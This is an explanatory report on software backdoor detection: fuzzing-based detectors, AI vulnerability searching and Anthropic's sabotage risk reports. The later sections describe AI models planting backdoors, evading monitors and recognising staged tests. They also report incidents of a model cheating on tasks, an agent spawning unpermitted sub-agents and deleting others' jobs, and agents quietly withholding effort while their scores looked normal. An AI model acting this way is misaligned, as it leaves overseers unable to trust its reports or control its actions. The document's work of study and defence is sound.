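The second step has to find the secret trigger. Guessing a whole password at random would take far too long, but modern fuzzers can often work it out piece by piece. Ten minutes is a common limit for fuzzing in CI, and Lily's own analysis adds only seconds.

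### Three attacks it would probably have stopped

vsFTPd is a program that lets people transfer files to and from a server. In 2011 someone replaced a release on its download site with a copy that gave full control of the server to anyone who put ":)" in the username.

When the researchers ran Lily on this release, the fuzzer generated a username containing ":)". The program then waited for a network connection and prepared to run a shell, which accepts any command. None of the saved inputs had caused that combination of system calls, and the previous release did not produce it for the same username. The two releases differed by 1,407 lines in five files, but Lily's report narrowed these down to seven lines in one file, and a programmer reading those lines could see that they gave strangers access to a shell.

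*Not In My Git Yard* concludes that Lily could also have prevented attacks on ProFTPD, another file-transfer program, and on the PHP programming language. The researchers planted each backdoor in a single code change and ran Lily on it 20 times:

| Software | What the attackers changed | Time to detection | Trials in which Lily found the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProFTPD, 2010 | Source files on the download server | About 3 days | 14 of 20 |
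| vsFTPd, 2011 | A release on the download site | 2 or 3 days | 20 of 20 |
| PHP, 2021 | The source repository | At most about 12 hours for the first commit | 16 of 20 |

The ProFTPD attackers broke into the server on 28 November, and the project learned of the altered files on 1 December, according to CERT-Renater's *ProFTPD Compromise Report* (2010). Debian's *CVE-2010-20103* records that the tampered version stayed in distribution until 2 December. A message by HD Moore on the Openwall security mailing list helps date the vsFTPd tampering to 30 June or 1 July. The program's author, Chris Evans, published a warning on 3 July.

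In the PHP attack, someone pushed a malicious commit under the name of the language's creator, Rasmus Lerdorf. The developer Nikita Popov removed it, and about 12 hours after the first push the attacker pushed another commit under Popov's name. Popov (2021) at first suspected a break-in at the project's server. A week later PHP reported that the attacker had used passwords, possibly from a leaked user database. Lily examines only what the code does, so it would not have needed any of this information. But the attacker pushed directly to the repository, so Lily would have had to run on every push, not just on pull requests.

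ProFTPD is the least certain of the three. When the researchers planted its backdoor in four ordinary releases, Lily found it in only 34 of 80 trials, or 43%.

Simpler checks could have exposed all three. Evans's signature check failed on the tampered vsFTPd file, so anyone who ran the same check before installing it would have seen the failure within seconds. Shnurapet (2011), in *vsftpd in the news*, asked whether Fedora's packagers verified such signatures. ProFTPD also published signatures. PHP had not required its developers to sign their commits, and after the attack they discussed making signing compulsory.

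Lily is therefore most useful when harmful code has a valid signature, as it would if a trusted maintainer or an authorised coding agent had submitted it. Lily's developers did not test it on the XZ Utils backdoor, because fuzzing could not have triggered that backdoor in a reasonable time.

### How it did across 13 projects

The evaluation used 13 backdoored commits, one for each project, and 50 backdoored releases. Three of the backdoors were real and ten were made for research. The researchers also ran Lily on 432 harmless commits and 50 harmless releases. Fuzzing is partly random, so they repeated every test 20 times.

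Lily detected the backdoor in 233 of 260 commit trials (90%) and 828 of 1,000 release trials (83%). It raised false alarms in 17 of 8,640 trials on harmless commits (0.2%) and 43 of 1,000 on harmless releases (4.3%). Releases are harder to check because each one combines many changes.

To see what each of Lily's two conditions contributed, the researchers also ran it with only one of them:

| When Lily raises an alarm | False alarms on commits | False alarms on releases |
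|---|---|---|
| The behaviour is unusual for the new version | 14% | 20% |
| The old version does not behave this way | 10% | 58% |
| Both | 0.2% | 4.3% |

If the two conditions had produced false alarms independently, about 1.4% of harmless commits would have met both. The actual rate was one seventh of that, partly because both conditions have to hold for the same input.

False alarms were spread unevenly across projects. Seven commits caused all 17 false alarms among commits, and four of them, all huge merges in PHP, caused 12. Among releases, two versions of libsndfile, a sound library, caused 40 of the 43 false alarms. Each set off Lily in all 20 trials, so running it again would not have cleared them.

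Detection varied too, from 65% to 100% for commits and from 39% to 100% for releases. The researchers attribute the lowest release figures to old fuzzing setups. Lily found each backdoor in at least one of 20 trials, so repeating a check can help. If two independent runs on the ProFTPD change each have a 70% chance of success, there is a 91% chance that at least one succeeds. The extra run takes another ten minutes and may raise more false alarms.

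The 90% figure may be optimistic. The research team had collected these backdoors for an earlier tool, so they knew them when they designed Lily. They also have not yet tested Lily on live projects, which would take years of work with the maintainers.

### How many alarms would be real

Suppose that one commit in 100,000 contains a backdoor. Using the formula from the first section, Lily would raise about 0.9 real alarms and 200 false ones per 100,000 commits, so roughly one alarm in 223 would be real. Other base rates give very different results:

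| Commits with a backdoor | Real alarms per 100,000 commits | False alarms per 100,000 commits | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 200 | 1 in 23 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 | 200 | 1 in 223 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.09 | 200 | About 1 in 2,200 |

For releases, even a base rate of one in 1,000 would make only about one alarm in 53 real.

This is bearable because each alarm should take little time to check. In the release tests, Lily's reports on real backdoors averaged between one and 12 lines, depending on the project. For PHP, a maintainer would read 11 lines instead of more than two million changed ones. Every report pointed to the right code. Reports also include the input that triggered the behaviour, so a maintainer can run it and see what happens.

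Kokkonis and colleagues estimate that it takes about two minutes to judge a report from Rosa, their earlier tool. At that speed, one person could check all of Lily's alarms on 100,000 commits in under seven hours. But they measured report length only for real backdoors. About 222 of every 223 alarms would be false, and these may take longer to dismiss, especially if they come from a huge merge.

A single project would also see few false alarms. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, has had about 20,500 commits since 2016. At the average rate, Lily would have raised about 41 false alarms, or four a year. PHP might see many more, because 1.7% of the trials on its harmless commits raised false alarms. Over its roughly 71,000 commits since 2011, that would mean three false alarms every two weeks, although the researchers' sample may have contained more large changes than usual.

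*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) puts GitHub's volume in August 2026 at 2.9 billion commits. A false-alarm rate of 0.2% would mean 5.8 million false alarms that month.

### Older backdoors and projects without fuzzing

Lily checks only what a change adds. It is not meant to find a backdoor that was already in the program when the project started using Lily, because the old and new versions both contain it. The researchers suggest auditing the existing program once with Rosa and then using Lily on later changes.

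Rosa has no earlier version to compare with, so it fuzzes the same program twice. The first round lasts one minute and collects examples of ordinary behaviour, and the second can last for hours. For each new input, Rosa finds the example that took the most similar path through the program, and reports the input if the two caused different types of system call. This works because the first round is probably too short to find a secret trigger.

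Kokkonis and colleagues tested Rosa on 17 backdoors and found each of them in at least some runs. Successful runs took an hour and a half on average. Rosa found the backdoor in a Belkin router only after they gave the fuzzer more suitable starting inputs. It detected the backdoor in every run where the fuzzer triggered it, but in 24 of the 180 eight-hour runs the fuzzer never did. Rosa also produced an average of about seven reports per program for a person to check, which is acceptable in an occasional audit but too many for every commit.

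Lily depends on fuzzing in the same way. A project needs a harness, the code that passes generated inputs to the program, and the harness determines which parts the fuzzer can reach. Across 337 commits that changed code, the harnesses in use at the time let the fuzzer run only about 32% of the changed lines on average. More recent harnesses usually reached nearly all of them. A project should therefore check how much of a change the fuzzer ran before trusting a clean result.

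OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software, had helped about 1,000 projects by August 2023, and those projects are probably the easiest places to start. The invoicing company would first have to write a fuzzing harness. Even with a harness, Lily checks only for backdoors, not for missing permission checks or other flaws that look like honest mistakes.

The researchers also tested Lily's resistance to deliberate evasion and built a stricter mode, which raises more false alarms.

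### Detectors that read the history or the code

Some detectors look for unusual behaviour by contributors without running the program. *Not In My Git Yard* discusses one that Ganz and colleagues published in 2023. It detected 15 of 19 attacks (79%), with an average false alarm rate of 10.75%. At a base rate of one in 100,000, about one alarm in 13,600 would be real. This detector can be compared only roughly with Lily, because the two faced mostly different attacks and Lily's developers could not get the older tool to run.

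Ravich and Fire (2026), in *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories*, trained a model on more than 20 years of Linux kernel commits to recognise a developer's style. The model compares each new commit and its description with the same person's earlier work. They then applied it to 26,680 PHP commits, two of which were forged. A reviewer starting with the commits the model rated most suspicious would have reached both forgeries after reading 274 harmless commits.

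This method needs no harness and can work on a project in another programming language without retraining. But it looks for someone using another person's name, so it has much less evidence to use when a saboteur works from their own account, as Jia Tan did. It also needs a long enough record of each developer's work. Ravich and Fire did not separate commits written with AI from the rest, and they don't know how these affect the results. If several developers use the same coding agent, their commits will probably become harder to tell apart.

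Language models can read code directly. *MalTotal* (2026) aims to check millions of repositories, so to keep the cost down it has models read only the code around sensitive operations. For a closer review, a model can read a whole change and explore the rest of the project.

In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models this way on 265 real changes that had introduced security flaws. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws, and all eight missed 23 of them. In 68% of the misses, the model pointed to a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. The flaws were accidental and came from large projects such as Firefox, so the figures can't show how well the same models would find backdoors.

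A wrong explanation matters even when the reviewer blocks the change. Chen and colleagues describe a pull request that let users open data from other people's projects. An AI reviewer blocked it, but only because of an unrelated problem with how a web page displayed secrets, and fixing that problem would have left the vulnerability in place. Across 12 real vulnerabilities, the commercial reviewer CodeRabbit blocked ten of the changes but correctly explained and supported only four of those decisions. PRGuard, the researchers' own tool, also blocked ten and explained all ten correctly, but it had an advantage because an earlier run of PRGuard had found these vulnerabilities.

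A maintainer can check an alarm from Lily by running the input that caused it. A language model's explanation may take longer to verify, but the model can review code that no fuzzer reaches and look for flaws other than backdoors.

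## Searching existing code for hidden flaws

Checks such as Lily examine new changes, so they leave older flaws in place. Finding those flaws means searching the existing code, which until recently took so much skilled work that many flaws lasted for years. AI systems have made searching much easier since 2025, and they now report flaws faster than developers can repair them.

### How long flaws stay hidden

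A vulnerability in open-source software typically goes undetected for 218 weeks, just over four years, according to GitHub's study *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021). Developers then take another 4.4 weeks to release a fix. The four-year figure is probably too high because GitHub counted every version covered by a fix as affected. Fixes often cover all versions up to a certain one, and the oldest may not have had the flaw.

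Tracing each flaw back through the project's history is more precise. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) looked for the commits that had added the faulty lines behind 549 Android vulnerabilities. The average time from those commits to the patch was between 883 and 1,350 days (about 2.4 to 3.7 years), though individual flaws varied widely.

Dangerous flaws don't reliably come to light sooner. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) notes that its results contradict an earlier Android study in which severe vulnerabilities lasted longer. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) concludes that severity doesn't matter in the kernel.

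A planted flaw that looked like an honest mistake could have lasted about as long. Many of these projects already used fuzzing and audits, so the flaw could have lasted even longer if nobody had searched.

A flaw is useful to a saboteur for as long as someone can exploit it. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) measures this period from the release of the faulty version until users install the fix, so finding a flaw doesn't end its usefulness.

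### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a two-year competition for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. The organisers had inserted 63 flaws into real open-source programs, including the data-transfer tool curl, the network analyser Wireshark and XZ Utils.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. Some challenges required a system to search a whole program, and others only a recent change. To prove it had found a flaw, a system submitted an input that triggered the flaw, such as a file that crashed the program. It could also submit a patch, which had to remove the flaw without breaking anything else. The systems ran for about 143 hours.

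| Result of the final | Number | Share of inserted flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted flaws | 63 | 100% |
| Inserted flaws found | 54 | 86% |
| Inserted flaws patched | 43 | 68% |
| Real flaws found besides | 18 | – |

These figures come from the corrected version of DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), which first put the number of inserted flaws at 70. The teams also supplied patches for 11 of the real flaws. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the inserted flaws and patched 25%.

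DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the average cost at about $152 per task. A task could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on a scanner's warning, or a bundle of these, so this figure doesn't measure the cost of finding a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each inserted flaw found. That overstates the cost of finding one, because the money also paid for patches and for several teams finding the same flaws. Spread over seven teams and 53 challenges, the total comes to a little under $1,000 for one system to work on one challenge, which is probably the best guide to the price of a single search.

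### What a known number of flaws makes possible

The organisers knew there were 63 inserted flaws, so they could calculate a detection rate of 86% (54 of 63). Nobody can calculate a rate for the real flaws, because the total number in the programs is unknown.

The 86% is the combined result of seven systems, and a project that ran only one would find fewer flaws. The winning system, for example, failed on every challenge involving one Java library. The figure also covers two kinds of task. Only 33 of the 63 flaws were in challenges that required searching a whole program, while the other 30 were in a specified change, which is much less code to read.

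The inserted flaws were probably easier to find than a saboteur's would be, because a saboteur wants a flaw to last and the organisers needed flaws that contestants had some chance of finding. The organisers based most of the flaws on past vulnerabilities, and ordinary fuzzing, under good conditions, found 34 of the 63. They didn't score programs that lacked a fuzzing harness, so the results don't cover code that no harness reaches. A few of the flaws were backdoors that the organisers had labelled with the word "flag", and the repair was to delete them. The organisers disguised another backdoor, and no system patched it.

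The final also tested whether the systems could dismiss false warnings. The organisers sent out 13 warnings in the format that code scanners use, five of them false. One system that relied on a language model's judgement got 10 right and another got 9. Systems that accepted a warning only if they had an input that triggered the flaw could not show that a warning was false, because failing to trigger a flaw doesn't prove that it isn't there.

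### What searches found in 2026

The finalists went on to search other important open-source packages and had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. By then, general-purpose models were finding many flaws. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity.

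In April Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search their own software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), these partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Most of those 271 were probably in the code during the earlier search, so a search can stop finding vulnerabilities while others remain that a stronger model would find.

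By July the partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic figures reported in *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026). Anthropic thinks the true effect is at least five times larger, because only some partners answered its survey. Outsiders can't check either number. In June the security writer Bruce Schneier had already complained about the lack of detail (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, 2026).

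There is much better evidence for Anthropic's own searches of open-source software. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
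| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. That figure includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The rate may not hold for the 31,590 findings they didn't review, because Anthropic prioritizes serious findings.

The maintainers of curl were much harder to convince. In October they joined OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that periodically searches a project for vulnerabilities and reports the results without human review. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), they received 45 reports in a single email on 5 November, 44 of them rated low severity. Four days later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 34 published reports. The maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities,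 confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine, so they had confirmed only 24% of the 25 they had assessed.

Some of the difference comes from curl's code, which its developers have tested and audited for years, so few serious flaws may be left. The two rates also measure different things, because an outside firm checks whether a bug is real, while a maintainer decides whether anyone could exploit it in normal use. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, argues that AI is great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding their security context.

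In a pilot, GitHub and Microsoft checked AI findings before reporting them, cutting thousands of raw findings to 99 reports for six projects, according to Wolf and Cochran (2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

### The wait for repairs

Maintainers had patched 629 (12%) of the 5,087 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported to them. Some of the reports were only days old, so that share should rise. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, gives a harsher assessment. It counts 217 fixes, but only in Anthropic's public ledger, which omits some of the fixes in the dashboard's total. Between early September and early November, the ledger gained 15 fixes while Claude produced almost 12,000 new findings.

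VulnCheck also cites the ledger's 1,670 duplicates, which Anthropic defines as repeats of its own findings. VulnCheck probably misreads them as a sign that other people find and fix these flaws while Anthropic's reports wait.

The repair is often quick. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, though that average could only include flaws already patched. Most of the work comes before the repair. Stenberg says each report takes hours to days to assess and that better reports take longer. At four hours each, the 45 reports to curl would take one person four and a half working weeks. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. The outside firms can't keep up either, and Anthropic has confirmed flaws that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report.

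Companies that search their own code do much better at fixing flaws. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. They could change the code themselves, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. But organisations that use the software then have to test and install each patch, and one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) adds that AI coding tools are also increasing the work of updating components.

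AI can also write patches, but a patch that passes the tests may still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave the competition's flaws to two general patching agents, Claude Code and another, and had experts read the patches that passed every automatic check. The experts rejected 38% of Claude Code's patches and 46% of the other agent's. Some patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, and a few added new bugs. The better competition systems got 16% to 21% wrong. These were 2025 models, but the problem persists. Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, interviews a co-author of a newer study in which about half of the AI-written patches failed.

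A correct patch may not reach users. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses fixes that developers made on a project's main branch but never added to its released versions. Anyone running those versions still has the flaw, although it looks fixed in the project's history.

### Does repeated searching shorten a planted flaw's useful life?

Detection has clearly improved. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. The evidence on cost is weaker. OSS Scanner is free for projects, but Anthropic pays for the computing, so the price is poor evidence of what a search costs to run.

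Searching for vulnerabilities also avoids much of the base-rate problem that affects backdoor detectors, because it finds honest mistakes as well, and those need fixing anyway. Developers can therefore justify the search without assuming there is a saboteur.

To protect customers, a search has to find a flaw early enough for them to install the repair before anyone exploits it. In the first section's example, an outsider exploited the missing permission check 95 days after the merge. If the repair takes 14 days and customers install it a week later, a search has to find the flaw by day 74. If the invoicing company searches its code every 90 days, the chance that a search takes place by then is 74 ÷ 90, or 82%. If one search has a 60% chance of finding such a flaw, the chance of closing the gap in time is 0.82 × 0.6, or about 49%.

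Searching every 30 days allows two or three searches before day 74. The chance of finding a flaw rises to about 88% if the searches are independent, but is only 60% if the same model misses the same flaws every time. The real figure probably lies in between, and switching to a different or newer model should bring it closer to 88%. Mozilla's experience with Firefox supports this.

If the repair takes 90 days, however, even a search on the day of the merge is too late. Slow repairs were common before the recent surge in reports. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,094 vulnerabilities in which 26.4% remained unpatched 30 days after disclosure. A team with a long backlog would gain more from faster repairs than from more frequent searches.

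The 60% figure is invented, and it may be too high for a missing permission check. Some errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, are wrong in any program and often cause a crash that a tool can recognise. Letting one customer open another's invoice causes no crash. It is wrong only because of a rule about who may see what, and that rule may not be written anywhere in the code.

AI searches find some errors of this kind. Anthropic's dashboard lists 95 public records of vulnerabilities that Claude found. About two-thirds are memory errors, and five involve bypassing a login or permission check. One of the five let outsiders gain administrator rights in the chat program Rocket.Chat. The list can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because nobody knows how many such errors Claude missed. The invoicing company could improve its chances of finding them by writing down its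 permission rules and asking the model to check the code against each one.

In projects that repair flaws promptly, repeated searching therefore probably shortens the useful life of planted flaws that resemble common mistakes. The 2026 totals don't show by how much, because they don't include the age of the flaws. Repeating the Android study on flaws that AI has found since 2025 would help measure the change.

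### Attackers can run the same searches

Attackers can also use AI to search the code, and unlike defenders, they don't have to repair the flaws they find. An outsider could find a planted flaw and exploit it before the saboteur does, so better searching may make the harm happen sooner if the defenders don't search first.

Fixing a flaw can also alert attackers to it, because open-source developers often publish a fix before most users can install it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can turn such public clues into working attacks, so keeping the details secret for a few weeks protects users less than it used to. Flaws that are fixed on the main branch but not in released versions are especially risky, because attackers can learn from the fix what to look for.

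So far, VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 flaws in public vulnerability records that it has traced to Anthropic's research. It takes this as evidence that the danger has been exaggerated. But its count leaves out attacks that nobody noticed and flaws that attackers found and never reported.

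## How Anthropic assesses the risk that its own models plant backdoors

Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, so the company needs to assess whether its models might hide flaws there for a later model to use. It publishes its assessments in documents originally called sabotage risk reports. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible", and METR agreed. In August Anthropic raised the rating to "low". No such backdoor has been found, so there is no data on how long one would take to cause harm or be detected. The assessments rest on an argument about what would happen if a model tried to plant one.

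### What a sabotage risk report is

A sabotage risk report sets out a developer's case that its models are unlikely to help cause a catastrophe by undermining the organisation that uses them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the first attempt at one. It took six months and information from hundreds of people, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025).

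Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of 11 February 2026 covers Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. The same month, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) extended the assessment to the whole company, including models that only its staff use. Anthropic promised to update that report every three to six months.

Unlike the usual definition of sabotage, Anthropic's February definition includes harm that a model does inadvertently and excludes tampering that does not raise the risk of a later catastrophe. The missing permission check in the invoicing program would not qualify, even if the agent had removed the check on purpose.

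The February reports examine eight pathways to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of later models. In the third pathway, code backdoors, a model adds security holes to Anthropic's systems that staff are unlikely to notice but later models can easily find. The harm comes only when a later model uses one of these holes, which could be long after the code is merged.

### The February argument about backdoors

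Anthropic first considers whether Opus 4.6 would try to plant backdoors. Earlier Claude models had shown no warning signs in wide use, and Anthropic considered its training tasks too narrow to teach a model to seek power. Its researchers had also tried to create misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, and found it hard to make the misbehaviour subtle or consistent. Staff gave Opus 4.6 staged opportunities to misbehave, some in work on important internal code, and saw no skilful, consistently subtle sabotage.

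Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have a lasting harmful goal. It was less sure that the model would never turn harmful in some unusual situation, because ruling this out depends on which situations the tests include.

Planting a useful backdoor would also be hard. The backdoor would have to make Anthropic's systems much easier to break into than their existing flaws do. A later model would have to find it much more easily than staff could, without being so capable that it hardly needed the backdoor. Anthropic thinks this would take careful strategy, many attempts or both. It also thinks Opus 4.6 was poor at long, complex plans and at reasoning without writing its thoughts down.

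AI has found a great many vulnerabilities since then, which gives this argument some support. If a later model can find plenty of accidental flaws, one planted flaw adds little. Repairing the accidental flaws would make a planted one more valuable, but the searches that found them might find the planted one too.

Anthropic then considers what people and monitors would catch. Engineers see much of what Claude does as they work with it, software reviews a sample of stored Claude Code sessions, and pull requests go through further checks. Anthropic says it reviews security-related code much more consistently than early research code. Limits on network traffic could also stop someone from using a backdoor that every reviewer missed.

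Anthropic argues that catching even a small share of attempts would probably be enough, because a few clear cases would lead it to look for others and restrict the model. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each attempt has an independent 10% chance of detection:

| Attempts | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 20 | 88% |

The argument is therefore strong for a model that tries often, but weak for one that needs only one or two attempts. Anthropic classifies backdoors as a pathway that needs few harmful actions, each difficult. Much of the reassurance has to come from that difficulty, which decreases as models improve.

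For this pathway, Anthropic rates the model's unwillingness to plant backdoors, the monitoring and the ordinary security measures as "moderate" protections. It admits that its automatic monitors did not cover all internal use and that it had not tested them from end to end.

For outside customers, Anthropic had no monitoring aimed at sabotage beyond voluntary reports from users and researchers. A company whose agent writes invoicing software can be somewhat reassured by the evidence about the model's behaviour, but Anthropic's internal checks don't protect the company.

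### METR's reviews

METR (2025) had already reviewed the pilot. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), its staff read an unredacted copy of the February report on Opus 4.6 and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. METR judged each claim and the reasoning behind it separately:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the claim | METR's view of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
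| Its training is unlikely to produce lasting harmful goals | Mostly agrees | Significant issues |
| Its assessment found no evidence of such goals | Agrees | Sufficient |
| Opus 4.6 could not hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain | Significant issues |
| Opus 4.6 has limited ability to reason covertly or carry out long plans | Agrees | Significant issues |
| Backdoors add little to the risk | Agrees | Sufficient |
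| The overall risk is very low but not negligible | Agrees | Significant issues |

METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about the tests of the model's behaviour. A model may behave well because it recognises that a test is staged, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how often this happened or what difference it made. METR also pointed to misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had partly missed. Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs of METR's tasks, compared with five for its predecessor, though METR did not check the two models in the same way.

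METR also found little evidence for the limits on the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought that better tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) again raised doubts about staff surveys. This weakness matters for backdoors because Anthropic's argument relies heavily on how difficult they would be for the model to plant.

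METR said it was more confident in the overall conclusion because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence against reckless behaviour, but very weak evidence against backdoors meant for later models. The SolarWinds backdoor went unnoticed for almost ten months while intruders were using it.

METR asked Anthropic to do several things:

- have people try to get harmful work past its pull request review and its monitoring of Claude Code
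- raise the monitored share of Claude Code use from 10% to nearly 100%
- use several different language models in important reviews, in case one model misses something or colludes
- replace the staff survey with tests that could show what the model cannot do

Anthropic revised its report, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review. METR says Anthropic had it reword only one minor point, to protect confidential information, and that it wants no such veto over future reviews.

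### From "very low" to "low"

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) called the risk from Claude Mythos Preview very low, but higher than for earlier models. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the risk rating in the summary of its Mythos 5 system card, a document describing a model's abilities and safety tests, from "low" to "very low". But seven weeks later, the August report rated the risk as low.

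*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes and discusses Anthropic's August report at length. Anthropic attributed the higher risk rating to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, but thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". The new rating therefore reflects less confidence in the old argument more than new evidence about backdoors. Mowshowitz points out that the ratings have no strict definitions, so nobody can say how large the increase was.

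The August argument breaks the risk into parts. For each kind of misalignment:

risk = chance that it occurs × harm expected if it occurs × share of that harm that nobody prevents

Anthropic applies this to three kinds:

| Kind of misalignment | Why Anthropic thinks the risk is low | Would Anthropic prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | It would do little catastrophic harm | Probably |
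| Unknown and present in many situations | It is very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and limited to certain situations | It would do little harm, though Anthropic is less confident of this | Probably |

The formula is sound, but Anthropic has no measurements to put into it. Many of the judgements also depend on the claim that its models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do. Anthropic accepts that if this is wrong, many of its other claims fail too.

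A training mistake by Anthropic has made that claim harder to check. In an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5, the model's written reasoning accidentally influenced its rewards. A model trained this way can learn to write reasoning that earns rewards instead of reasoning that shows what it is doing. Anthropic thinks the error made Mythos Preview's reasoning less useful for monitoring.

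Anthropic wrote that mitigating backdoors "should be possible" and that it would invest in this as needed. Mowshowitz wanted a firm commitment about when it would act and what it would do. The demand is fair because a promise to deal with backdoors later helps only if something prompts Anthropic to look for them.

### More code from Claude, and more checks by Claude

In June, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. According to Webull, the August report put Claude's share of code merged into production at a "large majority".

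This matters because Anthropic wrote in the February reports that serious sabotage would be highly plausible if models routinely did major technical work with very little human oversight. It considered such sabotage very unlikely if people were heavily involved in reviewing the models' work and the models could not do complex tasks reliably. Claude's share of the code doesn't show how closely people review it, but the more code Claude writes, the more there is to review.

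In August, Anthropic described a system in which Claude Opus 4.8 reviews pull requests. Mowshowitz infers that people no longer do most of the company's code review. If he is right, changes that only Claude reviews would not meet SLSA's two-person rule. Two Claude models may also miss the same flaws, so METR's advice to use different models also applies here.

Anthropic expanded its monitoring. By August, one monitor covered all output that Claude produced with extended reasoning in the most common agent tools, for most internal users. Another, which also read the prompts, covered a quarter of the potentially important actions in the most common coding tools. Anthropic monitored much of the remaining traffic far less. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the incidents behind the new rating occurred where Anthropic sampled only 0.2% of the traffic.

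A METR staff member spent three weeks testing the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. This partly meets the request METR made in the spring.

The monitors' alarms pass through a second stage, which cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, and researchers then read about 50 transcripts a week. In two of the cases that Anthropic tested, however, the second stage also discarded most of the real problems. If it kept 40% of them, the ratio of real to false alarms would still be about 74 times what it was before, so this stage could be worth using for common problems. It is less suitable for backdoors, because there may be only one and this stage could discard it.

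In one incident, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not monitor gave an agent an open-ended task on machines with access to very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that could act without asking permission. Staff found out because the agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. The XZ backdoor was also discovered through a side effect, slow logins.

### The agents that withheld effort

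The August report also describes a group of agents that quietly stopped doing part of a research task. For a controlled safety experiment, Anthropic had asked them to look for new kinds of training data that make a model misaligned. According to Mowshowitz, Claude was willing to improve existing methods but not to invent new ones.

The agents kept their notes in a shared notebook, and the reluctance spread from one agent to others. They continued to produce results, and their automatic scores looked normal. It was three days before a person read the notebook and discovered what had happened.

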